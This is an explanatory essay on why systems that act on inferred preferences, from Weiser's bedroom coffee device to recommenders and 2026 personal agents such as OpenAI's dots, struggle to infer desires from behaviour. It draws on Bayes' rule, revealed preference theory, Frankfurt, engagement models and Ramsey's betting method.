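# Inferring human desires from behaviour: why it is hard for AI systems that act on inferred preferences

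## What it means to infer a desire from behaviour, and which systems do it

Inferring a desire from behaviour means working out what a person wants from what they do. People constantly do this with each other, and engineers have tried for decades to build machines that do it for their users. In a 1991 article for *Scientific American*, the computer scientist Mark Weiser described an early example, a bedroom device that treats a sleeper's restless rolling in the morning as a sign that they will soon want coffee. The sleeper has said nothing about coffee, so the device has to infer the desire from movement in the bed.

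The philosophers Johnny Hartz Søraker and Philip Brey discuss Weiser's bedroom example in an article for Phillips and Wiegerling's special journal issue, *Ethical Challenges of Ubiquitous Computing* (2007). In the example, a device infers from a sleeper's movements whether she wants coffee. Even a case this small presents a designer with several problems. The designer has to decide whether the device should look for what the sleeper would pick on the spot or what she would be glad of later. The device has to allow for her beliefs, since she will not get up for coffee if she thinks the tin is empty. It also needs a model of how wanting coffee shows in a person's movements, and the movements have to be clear enough to read. Then it has to make the coffee, ask, or do nothing, and afterwards somebody has to find out whether the guess was right. AI systems that now spend money and send messages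 based on such guesses face the same problems.

### Behaviour, desire and preference

Behaviour is what a sensor or a log can record, such as rolling over, opening an email or turning up the heating. A desire is a state of wanting something, which helps to cause behaviour but is separate from it. A sleeper can want coffee and lie still, or roll over only because the room is hot.

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. Suppose the sleeper wants both coffee and another half hour in bed. If she can't have both, her preference is the one she ranks higher. A machine that acts for someone usually needs this ranking, because acting means choosing one option and giving up others, but a single sign, such as rolling over, is evidence about one desire at most.

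An inferred preference is one that a system attributes to someone who never stated it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of how ChatGPT remembers its users, includes an example. A user who writes "I'm vegetarian" has stated a constraint, whereas one who writes "I live near San Francisco" has stated only a fact, which the company counts as an "implicit" preference for local suggestions. That guess is usually sensible, but it is a poor one when the user is planning a holiday.

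### Who makes the link

A computer has always needed some link between what its user does and what its user wants. With a keyboard and mouse, the user makes the link herself. She works out what she wants and then performs a special action that the machine can hardly mistake. Søraker and Brey call this "digital" behaviour, and they point out that nobody double-clicks on a paper document. For machines that respond to more natural behaviour, they distinguish three ways of making the link:

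- The maker can fix it in advance. Their example is the Clapper, a switch that turns a lamp on or off when someone claps in a set way.
- The user can set it, as with mobile phones that let their owners record a voice command for a particular function.
- The device can learn it, by observing what the user naturally does and inferring how that relates to what the user wants. They call such a system user-adaptive, and Weiser's bedroom device is their illustration.

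One product can combine all of these, but only a user-adaptive system raises the whole problem of inferring desires. The Clapper can go wrong when its owner applauds something on television, because it fails to tell one kind of clapping from another. But the meaning of a clap directed at the lamp is clear, since the maker defined it and the owner claps to get light. The meaning of a recorded voice command is equally clear, because the user chose it.

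Rolling over in bed has no set meaning. The sleeper does not do it to get anything from the device, and one person may roll over when they want coffee while another does so because of a bad mattress. The system has to learn the connection for each person, who may never find out what it has learned. Søraker and Brey's own objections concern how people must behave for such inference to work at all.

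### What one observation is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far an observation should change an estimate. It uses three numbers: the probability of the desire before the device has observed anything (the prior), the probability of the behaviour if the desire is present, and the probability of the behaviour if the desire is absent.

Say that the sleeper wants coffee on half of all mornings, so the prior is 0.5. On mornings when she wants it she rolls about with probability 0.6, and on the other mornings with probability 0.2. Out of 100 mornings, she wants coffee on 50 and rolls on 30 of those. On the 50 mornings when she does not want coffee, she rolls on 10. That makes 40 mornings of rolling, and on 30 of them she wants coffee, which is three in four. As a formula:

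P(coffee | rolling) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The bar means "given". Rolling raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.75, so a device that made coffee every time she rolled would be wrong one time in four. She wants coffee on 20 of the 60 mornings when she lies still, so stillness lowers the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.33.

The arithmetic is easy, but each of the three numbers needs a source, and the answer changes considerably when they change. If a person wants coffee only one morning in ten, the same rolling gives a probability of only 0.25 that she wants it. In a hot week, when she rolls with probability 0.6 whether or not she wants coffee, rolling gives no evidence about whether she wants it, and the estimate stays at the prior.

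A designer might take the prior from a log of past mornings, or from the average of other customers until the log is long enough. The probabilities of rolling are harder to estimate, because the designer needs mornings sorted by whether the sleeper wanted coffee, and no sensor records that. The designer has to use a proxy, such as whether the sleeper drank the coffee or said yes when asked. But these are also behaviour, and she might drink it because it was already made, or say yes because she was half asleep. A system can therefore have years of data about one person without a single direct observation of a desire.

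When a large AI model reads someone's email, its guesses about what they want also depend on how common a desire is among people in that position, and on how much more likely the evidence is if the person has the desire than if they don't. The model does not write these out as three numbers.

### From ambient intelligence to personal agents

Weiser called his vision ubiquitous computing, meaning many small computers built into ordinary surroundings. Ambient intelligence, a later version, added interfaces that build a profile of each user and adapt to the situation. Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, traces it to a 1999 proposal by Philips Research, part of the Dutch electronics company. The European Commission's advisory group on information technology research adopted the vision the same year. In 2001 the European Union made it the leading theme of its information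 technology research for 2002 to 2006, a programme with a budget of 3.7 billion euros. Nokia and Siemens also endorsed it, and the advisory group predicted that many applications could be on sale by 2010.

Inferred preferences appear throughout the scenarios that Brey collects. A refrigerator tracks what a family eats, draws up a shopping list, gets prices from five supermarkets and orders from the cheapest. A heating system sets a room's temperature based on what it infers about the people who use it. The consultancy Accenture envisaged "autonomous purchasing objects", which would do their own shopping once their owners authorised them.

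David Tennenhouse, then vice president of Intel Research, argued that machines should guess what people want, partly because a person surrounded by hundreds of networked devices cannot give orders to each of them. If every device waited for instructions, the owner would spend the day passing information from one machine to another. He wanted devices to anticipate people's needs and act on them, which would free people for more important work.

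Software now does much of what furniture and appliances did in those scenarios. A learning thermostat comes closest to them. It records when people turn the heat up or down and whether anyone is at home, and builds a heating schedule from that. Recommendation systems work on a far larger scale. A video, music or shopping service records what each user opens, finishes, skips and buys. It compares that record with other users' records and puts at the top of the screen whatever it predicts this user is most likely to open or buy next. Strictly, this is a prediction of behaviour, but the company treats it as a good enough guide to what the user wants.

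In the autumn of 2026 two large companies released products that go further, called personal agents. These are AI assistants that have access to a user's accounts and devices and can start tasks without being asked. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September, and *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared using one to delegating work to an engineer or a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The comparison fits because a chief of staff who needed instructions for everything would be of little use.

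A dot mostly observes records, such as bills, messages and appointments. Each dot runs on its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When the user is not working with it, it looks through the user's connected apps for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) adds that dots also run scheduled checks between conversations and, as its title indicates, that the background research can read but not change anything. These records are very different evidence from movement in a bed, and many of them contain language, in which people sometimes say outright what they want.

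The Japanese version of the launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), has the fullest description of what a dot learns. It lists the user's preferences, their way of thinking and the standard of work they expect, and says the dot picks these up from feedback and from working with the user. OpenAI has explained how such learning works in ChatGPT's memory, which predates dots. When that feature began in April 2024, it depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. From April 2025 a background process also drew on past chats without any such request, and OpenAI built the 2026 version on that process. In Søraker and Brey's terms, the memory went from close to user-configured to user-adaptive in about two years. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, its sources can now include files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan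 and region.

Dots can act without being asked. The launch page describes an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot found the omission, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he had approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) gives household examples. A dot can catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It can also find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check whether the shop matches prices, and, with approval, start a refund request. The reporter Sabrina Ortiz, previously a sceptic about agents, turned the feature on and gave it no further input. In *Dots opens up* (2026), she writes that the observations it began sending her "honestly amazed" her. This is one person's impression, but it shows how little a user now has to say before a dot starts inferring what they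 want.

The same December update opened dots to Europe and made them available worldwide on ChatGPT Plus. Until then, individual users had needed the more expensive Pro plan. The update also let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords. Ortiz reports that OpenAI is working on letting dots join meetings to take notes, which would add live conversation to what they observe.

Meta released its agent, Muse, to people aged 18 and over on 8 September, three weeks before dots came out (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Muse shops, sends emails and plans trips for its user (Bell, *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, 2026). Each user gets a separate virtual machine, and Meta promises to keep conversations away from advertising (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, 2026). Such errands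 require inference even when the user has asked for them. A request to book a hotel in Lisbon doesn't specify the price, the district or whether breakfast matters, and an agent that doesn't ask about each of these has to rely on what it has inferred about the user. Negotiating requires more inference, since the agent needs some idea of what its user would give up to get a lower price.

OpenAI chose its examples to sell a product, and several are easy cases under Bayes' rule. Almost everyone who could get $300 back wants it, so the prior is close to 1 and the software needs very little information about the particular person. The invoice is nearly as easy, although some writers waive the fee for a friend's magazine and never mention that in an email. Another of OpenAI's examples, watching for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences, is harder. People want very different things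 from a home, so the agent can't rely on a high prior and has to learn from this user's own searches and messages. But someone who looks only at small flats near a station may love short commutes or may think nothing else is affordable.

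## Choosing what to infer: choices, considered preferences or welfare

A system that infers what someone wants needs a target, meaning the fact about the person that its guess should match. Designers can choose from at least four targets, and the choice changes what the system does. Suppose Ruth, who has to get up at six, is still scrolling through videos on her phone at 12:40 a.m.

- **What she will choose.** The next video in the queue is a furious argument about a local election, and she will watch it to the end.
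- **What she wants now.** She picked up the phone to unwind and would like something funny.
- **What she would endorse on reflection (her considered preference).** If she thought about it on a Sunday afternoon, with a record of her sleep in front of her, she would settle on twenty minutes of videos and then bed.
- **What is good for her.** She has slept badly for months and would probably do better with no phone in the bedroom. She has thought about that and rejected it, because this is the only part of the day she has to herself.

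An app built for the first target would queue the argument, one built for the second would look for comedy, one built for the third would stop after twenty minutes, and one built for the fourth would try to get the phone out of the room. All four could work from the same log of taps, but only a prediction of her choices can be checked directly against it. This is a large practical advantage, and on one respectable economic theory, preferences are nothing more than choices.

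### Reading preferences off choices

Economists in the 1930s explained purchases by assuming that consumers maximised utility, a quantity nobody knew how to measure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting again by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He wanted to define preference in terms of choice, without referring to mental states.

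As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires consistency, so she must not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and Ruth spends $10 on four coffees and two teas. Two coffees and four teas would have cost $8, so she passed over a bundle she could afford. The next week coffee costs $1 and tea $2, and she spends $10 on two coffees and four teas, although the first week's bundle would have cost only $8. She has violated the axiom, because no ranking that puts one bundle above the other fits her choices in both weeks.

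Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition in 1950 to rule out longer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Analysts have only a limited list of a person's purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that if such a list passes a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test, some utility function exists that every purchase on it would maximise. An economist can estimate such a function and use it to predict what the person will buy at new prices.

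Recommendation systems rest on a similar idea. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that many papers in that field assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

Ruth picks another video over sleep every time, so her choices are consistent and pass Samuelson's test. The test does not measure her regret in the morning.

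The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began to criticise revealed preference theory in 1973. He argued that a choice can "reveal" a preference only if there is an inner state behind the choice to reveal. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* concludes from this that whether behaviour expresses that state is an open, empirical question. People sometimes act to hide what they want.

Sen's essay *Rational Fools* (1977) discusses people who act against their own interest. He separated sympathy from commitment. If a colleague's exhaustion upsets Ruth, and she takes the colleague's shift partly to stop feeling bad, she acts from sympathy. If she takes it because it is her turn, and expects to be worse off, she acts from commitment. The rota is the same in both cases. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he complained that economists use one ordering to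 represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". His list includes most of Ruth's four targets. He wanted a structure that also ranks the orderings themselves, so that it can describe a person who acts on one ordering while thinking it would be better to act on another.

Sen later challenged the consistency condition itself. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory treats consistency as a property of choices alone, with no reference to motive. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) replied that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as aims or norms. He gives the example of a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but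 takes an apple when two are left. Adding the second apple seems to reverse the guest's ranking of an apple and nothing, but anyone who knows that it is rude to take the last one sees no inconsistency. An app that logged only what the guest took would miss this norm, and the guest's preference for apples would look inconsistent.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman's best-known objection to equating preferences with choices is that choices also reflect beliefs. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he believes it is avocado. An observer who concluded that Sam prefers to eat wasabi by the spoonful would make poor predictions about what he will eat next. Beck also objects that if preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, the preference cannot explain the choice, because nothing causes itself.

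Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter but includes them in the description of the options. Sam chose a spoonful of what he took to be avocado, and his choice isn't misleading when described that way. Thoma calls this a "limited mentalism". The economist has to know how people see their options, but preference itself is still a pattern in what they choose. Thoma also sees advantages in treating the mind as a black box, since economists can then stay out of disputes about psychological processes and their theory covers people who decide in very different ways. Beck answers that functionalism, a rival view, has the same advantages. On this view, a preference is whatever inner state plays a certain causal role between a person's circumstances, their other mental states and their behaviour. A preference can then cause choices, and the economist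 still doesn't need to know how the brain produces it.

Another of Thoma's examples, which Beck discusses, matters more for an assistant. A woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next to stay calm before a meeting. To fit both choices into one ranking, an economist has to describe the options finely, as coffee on a quiet day and tea before a meeting. Thoma takes this as a reason to doubt that economists' preferences are desires in the everyday sense, which are much coarser. The example is also a warning for designers, because a ranking fitted to the woman's past drinks includes her choice of tea before a meeting but not her reason for it, so it is little help in predicting what she will want on the morning of her driving test. Someone who knew that she drinks tea to stay calm would correctly expect her to want tea that morning too.

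Thoma's defence may well be good enough for economists who want to predict demand. But when an assistant acts for someone, the definition of preference has to allow for the assistant being wrong about what that person prefers. If Ruth's preference is just her pattern of choices, then an app that keeps her up until 1 a.m. has inferred her preference correctly, and her complaint the next morning doesn't identify a mistake. A designer needs a target other than her choices to count that night as an error.

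### Desires a person does not stand behind

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described one way people's actions can conflict with what they want. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as another video. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. People can want to have a desire without wanting it to move them to act. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but does not want to take it. Frankfurt called it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

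He then compared three addicts. One hates the craving and loses the struggle against it. Another is glad of the craving and would try to revive it if it faded. A third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no view about which of his desires he should act on. All three take the drug, so a record of drug-taking cannot distinguish them. Ruth's log likewise does not show how she feels about her desire to scroll. What she does about her scrolling would be better evidence, such as whether she sets a time limit, or deletes the app and reinstalls it two days later.

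Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. Ruth may wish she didn't want to scroll only because a magazine article made her ashamed of it. Watson thought the authority belonged to a person's values, meaning her judgements about what is worth doing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar problem for AI. Preferences exist at several levels of abstraction and over several time horizons, and it is unclear which of them a system should treat as authoritative. Targeting considered preferences partly solves this, because it excludes wishes based on shame that Ruth would no longer feel after an hour's thought. But she may never have done that thinking, in which case the system has to predict what she would conclude.

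Wanting and enjoyment can also change independently. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can use their faces to measure liking separately from how hard they work for food. In experiments published in 1989, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, yet their faces reacted to sugar as before. In a 2003 study, mice with unusually high dopamine went after a sweet reward more eagerly but showed no sign of liking it more. Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that in addiction, repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system more sensitive, so the craving can grow while the pleasure stays flat or fades.

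So "what she wants now" is ambiguous too. Ruth may feel a strong pull towards the next video but barely enjoy it when it plays. The animal experiments show that wanting and enjoyment can separate in a brain, but they don't measure how often this happens to people with phones.

### One record of clicks, two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyses how such conflicts affect a platform that learns from behaviour. Its opening example is a party guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps without meaning to. A kind host who refills the bowl makes things worse, though refilling a salad bowl would have been fine. The platform in the paper, like the host, is run only for its users' happiness and makes no money from their attention. It still fails them because it treats long sessions as evidence that they are happy.

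They model the user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each item, and if the item hooks it, the user moves straight on to the next one. Only when an item fails to hook it does the reflective self decide whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities drive the model:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
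- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time, such as sleep.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A session has two phases. Until the reflective self has had enough, the user watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that she stays only as long as items keep hooking her. That phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases gives:

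expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away and both figures are zero. In this example, v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the reflective self is interested for ten items on average. The platform then makes its videos steadily more moreish.

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Expected items watched | Expected benefit to her |
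|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| above 0.833 | 0 | 0 |

Her engagement rises until she gets nothing from the app, and just past that point she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. The platform's staff would see engagement improve steadily until the user went "cold turkey".

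Suppose the platform instead improves its videos, so that none of them hooks her but her reflective self stays interested for 14 items on average. She watches 14 items, as in the table's third row, but her benefit is 7 instead of 1. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the two cases.

Moreishness is not always bad in the model, because gripping videos are often better. If v = 1.5 + 0.4p, her benefit peaks at 6 when p is 0.5. A platform that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.9, where she watches almost 19 items and gains nothing.

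The result shows what can happen, but the paper doesn't estimate how much real scrolling belongs to the second phase. It does cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. It also assumes that users can accurately forecast their own benefit, which seems generous. Finally, it stipulates that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, though a critic could say that Ruth's daytime self is too strict and her midnight self is right to relax.

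In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so returning to it is better evidence of a user's deeper preferences than staying on it. Arpit Agarwal and colleagues built a recommender on this principle in 2024, using the times at which people return to a platform to judge whether its recommendations served those preferences.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Twitter, now X, was a good place to look for such a gap because it offered two versions of its feed. One ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The other showed the newest tweets from the accounts a user followed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so by the standard of revealed preference, they preferred it.

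In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American adults in February 2023 and asked them about tweets from their own feeds. The team collected the first ten tweets from each version of each person's feed, while a browser extension covered the screen so that nobody saw the tweets early. Participants then went through their roughly twenty tweets in random order and answered, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it and how it made them feel. The team had registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance.

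Over all tweets, people rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). But they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political tweets. The algorithm's picks also expressed much more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Ruth's election argument is the kind of item for which engagement and stated wishes differ.

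The differences are small, and the overall figure favours engagement. For most of what people read on Twitter, engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what they said they wanted, but it failed for politics. A designer could reasonably keep using clicks for recipes and football while distrusting them for political posts.

Milli and colleagues also rebuilt each feed from the ten tweets its owner had rated highest. Anger fell and happiness rose. The new feeds were also less partisan, but mainly because they had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want can therefore have its own drawbacks, for them or for everyone else. This finding is limited because the ten tweets came from a pool of about twenty, and the platform could have looked further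 for civil tweets from the other side.

A survey answer is also only a proxy for a considered preference. The audit compares two kinds of behaviour, engaging with a tweet and answering a question about it. The answer is probably closer to what a person would endorse, because the question makes them stop and think. But the participants were on a paid crowd-working site and answered the same questions about some twenty tweets in a row, which left much less room for reflection than Ruth's Sunday afternoon. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole.

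### Whether preferences should be the target at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for the right preferences, at least for an assistant that works across a person's whole life. They argue that a preference only ranks two options, and that people construct this ranking from reasons and values such as health, honesty or beauty. A system that learns the ranking without the reasons behind it is unlikely to extend it to new situations in ways the person would accept.

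Sometimes a person has no ranking of the options for a system to learn. One example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may rank neither option above the other without considering them equal. A system that gives every outcome a single score will still favour one, and may steer the person towards it before they have made up their mind.

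Preferences also change. When someone changes their mind because they have learned something, the system can aim at what they would want if better informed, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept as a partial solution. This approach fails when people's preferences drift, when they decide to live differently, or when they adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, because neither their old preferences nor their new ones are better informed. Aiming at whatever the person currently wants does not solve this, because the system can influence those wants too.

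They propose to align a system with standards that suit its role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant stays uncertain about what its user wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options and does not pretend to know which is best. It puts the user's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and it respects other people. They accept preferences as the target for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality. On this view, OpenAI's refund on a television is an easy case, while a dot that looks through everything its user has connected falls under the stricter standard. The assistant still has to infer preferences to help, but success is no longer defined as satisfying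 them.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) goes further and drops preferences from the basic explanation of behaviour. In this account, people act by completing a pattern, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Ruth scrolls because that is what someone like her does in bed with a phone. If so, her log may be better evidence of custom than of how she ranks her options. The theory is mainly about conduct among strangers, so it may fit a private habit less well. It also allows for personal tastes, which it treats as products of experience and culture, and an assistant could still try to learn those.

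The standard objection to all such alternatives is that they invite paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good. Sen has already answered this by arguing that people in oppressive circumstances may lower their expectations to fit, so their choices can be a poor guide to their interests. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, defends the older liberal view that choices are a reasonable indicator of what people value. Paternalism is a greater worry with an AI system, because whoever decides which of Ruth's choices to discount is likely to work for a company with interests of its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a good assistant respects its user's autonomy, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards it follows.

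That answer works best for choices like the emigrant's, where an assistant can set out the options and step back. It helps less at twenty to one in the morning, when the app must either start the next video or not. Following Ruth's choices would not make the app neutral either, since the company has already decided what goes in her queue. The charge of paternalism is strongest if the app tries to get the phone out of her bedroom, an idea she has considered and rejected, and weakest if she set the twenty-minute limit herself. If the app only infers that she would want a limit, the strength of the charge depends largely on how it made that inference. With little evidence about Ruth in particular, it has to rely on what its designers think a sensible person would conclude, and her considered preference becomes hard to tell from their view of what is good for her.

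## Why one action fits many combinations of belief and desire

Whichever target a designer chooses, the system has to work from what a person does, which depends on beliefs as well as desires, as in the example of Sam and the wasabi. Philosophers set out the general problem in the 1950s while debating behaviourism, the family of views that explain or define mental states by observable behaviour alone. Their argument convinced most of their colleagues that no piece of behaviour corresponds to a single desire.

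### How the argument defeated behaviourism

Logical behaviourism was a theory about what words like "thirsty" mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Amelia, whose being thirsty would mean only that she will tend to drink water if someone offers it. The theory explained how people learn to use such words about others without seeing into their minds. It would also have made things easier for designers of user-adaptive systems, because if wanting water were just a tendency to drink it, they would have nothing further to infer once they had a long enough log of Amelia's behaviour.

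Gilbert Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* (1949) made such views famous, described a gardener who expects rain. He leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and plants out more seedlings. Peter Geach replied in *Mental Acts* (1957) that this counts as expecting rain only if the gardener wants the garden to thrive. A resentful servant who hoped to ruin it might expect rain just as firmly and do none of these things. Geach also gave the example of Samuel Johnson, who did penance in Uttoxeter marketplace and may have stood there bareheaded until a threatened shower fell. Someone who did not know about the penance would not have guessed from his bare head that he expected rain. The philosopher U. T. Place, who quotes both examples in a largely sympathetic study of Ryle, adds that, conversely, knowing what someone wants does not tell us what they will do unless we also know what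 they think will get it.

In *Perceiving*, also from 1957, Roderick Chisholm tested whether a behaviourist could repair the theory. In his example, Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. A behaviourist might define this expectation as a bodily state that meeting her there would satisfy, or that failing to meet her would upset. But Jones may meet his aunt and take her for someone else, so the definition has to add that he recognises her. He may also be at the railway station but think it is the bus terminal, in which case meeting her there could surprise him, so the definition has to include his beliefs about where he is. If he has stopped caring about his aunt, it has to add that he is looking for her. Each repair brings back a belief or a desire, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

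Laboratory behaviourists got round this problem by keeping their rats well below normal weight, so they could assume the animals wanted food. With that desire fixed in advance, they could study what the rats learned, but a company can't fix its customers' desires in this way.

Place thinks the argument proves less than its supporters suppose. Voltage and resistance together determine the current in a wire, though nobody can predict it from either alone. Beliefs and desires could likewise be dispositions that produce behaviour only in combination. This is a fair defence of Ryle, but it doesn't help an observer who has to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour. A current of 2 amps could come from 12 volts across 6 ohms or from 240 volts across 120 ohms. An electrician can measure the resistance separately, but a device that watches someone has no such way to measure their beliefs.

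Functionalism, which largely replaced behaviourism, builds this dependence into its definitions. On this view, wanting coffee disposes a person to order it when someone offers it, provided she has no stronger desire to avoid it. This solves the problem of definition, but a designer still has to find out which of many possible sets of beliefs and desires a particular customer has.

### The coffee cup

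In their article for Phillips and Wiegerling's issue, Søraker and Brey apply the argument to machines. They describe a near-consensus that behaviour alone is not a reliable guide to desires, citing Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) and John Searle's *Rationality in Action* (2001). In their example, a person who wants coffee will take the cup in front of her only if she believes it holds coffee, does not believe it is poisoned and does not fear it will burn her. She may also take it because she wants the cup itself, fears that a nearby child will spill the coffee, or wants tea and believes the cup holds tea. They argue that people will have to change how they behave around devices that ignore this.

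A simplified version shows how much depends on belief. Leave out the child and the attractive cup, and say that the woman wants either coffee or tea, with equal probability. She believes that the cup holds one or the other, and what she wants has no effect on what she believes. She reaches for the cup exactly when she believes it holds the drink she wants. Let q be the probability that she believes it holds coffee. If she wants coffee, she reaches with probability q, and if she wants tea, she reaches with probability 1 − q. Bayes' rule then gives:

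P(wants coffee | reaches) = 0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q

The probability that she wants coffee is 0.9 if q is 0.9, 0.5 if q is 0.5, and 0.1 if q is 0.1. The same movement is therefore good evidence that she wants coffee, no evidence either way, or good evidence that she wants tea, depending entirely on what she is likely to believe.

Watching her for longer may not help. Suppose she reaches for the cup on 56 mornings out of 100, and the observer doesn't know how often she wants coffee or how often she believes the cup holds it. At least four combinations of those two frequencies would fit what the observer saw.

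| Probability that she wants coffee | Probability that she believes it is coffee | Mornings she reaches, out of 100 | Of those, mornings she wants coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 56 | 48 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 56 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 56 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 56 | 8 |

Even ten years of logs from a device that recorded only her reaching would not show whether she had usually wanted coffee or tea.

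The example refutes the idea that wanting coffee is the same thing as a pattern of reaching, but reaching is still evidence of what she wants. If she made the drink herself a minute ago, q is close to 1, and an observer who saw her make it can be confident about what she wants. So a system can infer desires without assuming behaviourism, but it needs information about beliefs.

A personal agent has the same problem with records. Suppose it finds a monthly charge for a streaming service its user has not opened since spring. She may be keeping the subscription for a series that returns in January, or she may believe she cancelled it in June. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, because she has done nothing. An email telling a friend that she had cancelled it would settle the question by showing what she believes.

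### Recovering beliefs and desires together from bets

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who died in 1930 at the age of 26, had devised a way to measure both unknowns using nothing but choices. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, assumes that people maximise expected utility. That is, they weigh the value of each possible result by how likely they think it is, and choose the option with the highest total. The method goes in a fixed order, which *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* sets out. With drinks as the prizes, it would work like this:

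1. Find an event that the person thinks is as likely as not, and whose outcome doesn't matter to her in itself. Ramsey called such events ethically neutral. A coin toss will usually do. Offer her coffee on heads and water on tails, or the reverse. If she prefers coffee to water but doesn't mind which of the two bets she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely.
2. Use the coin to measure her desires. Set coffee at 1 and water at 0, so that the bet is worth 0.5. If she would be equally happy with tea for certain, tea is also worth 0.5. A drink that she ranks level with a coin toss between tea and coffee is worth 0.75.
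3. Use those values to measure her other beliefs. Offer her a fresh coffee if the closed cup on the table holds coffee, and water if it does not. If she would be equally happy with tea for certain, her probability that the cup holds coffee is 0.5. If only the drink worth 0.75 matches the bet, her probability is 0.75.

In general, when she is indifferent between a sure prize and a bet:

probability of winning = (value of sure prize − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of losing)

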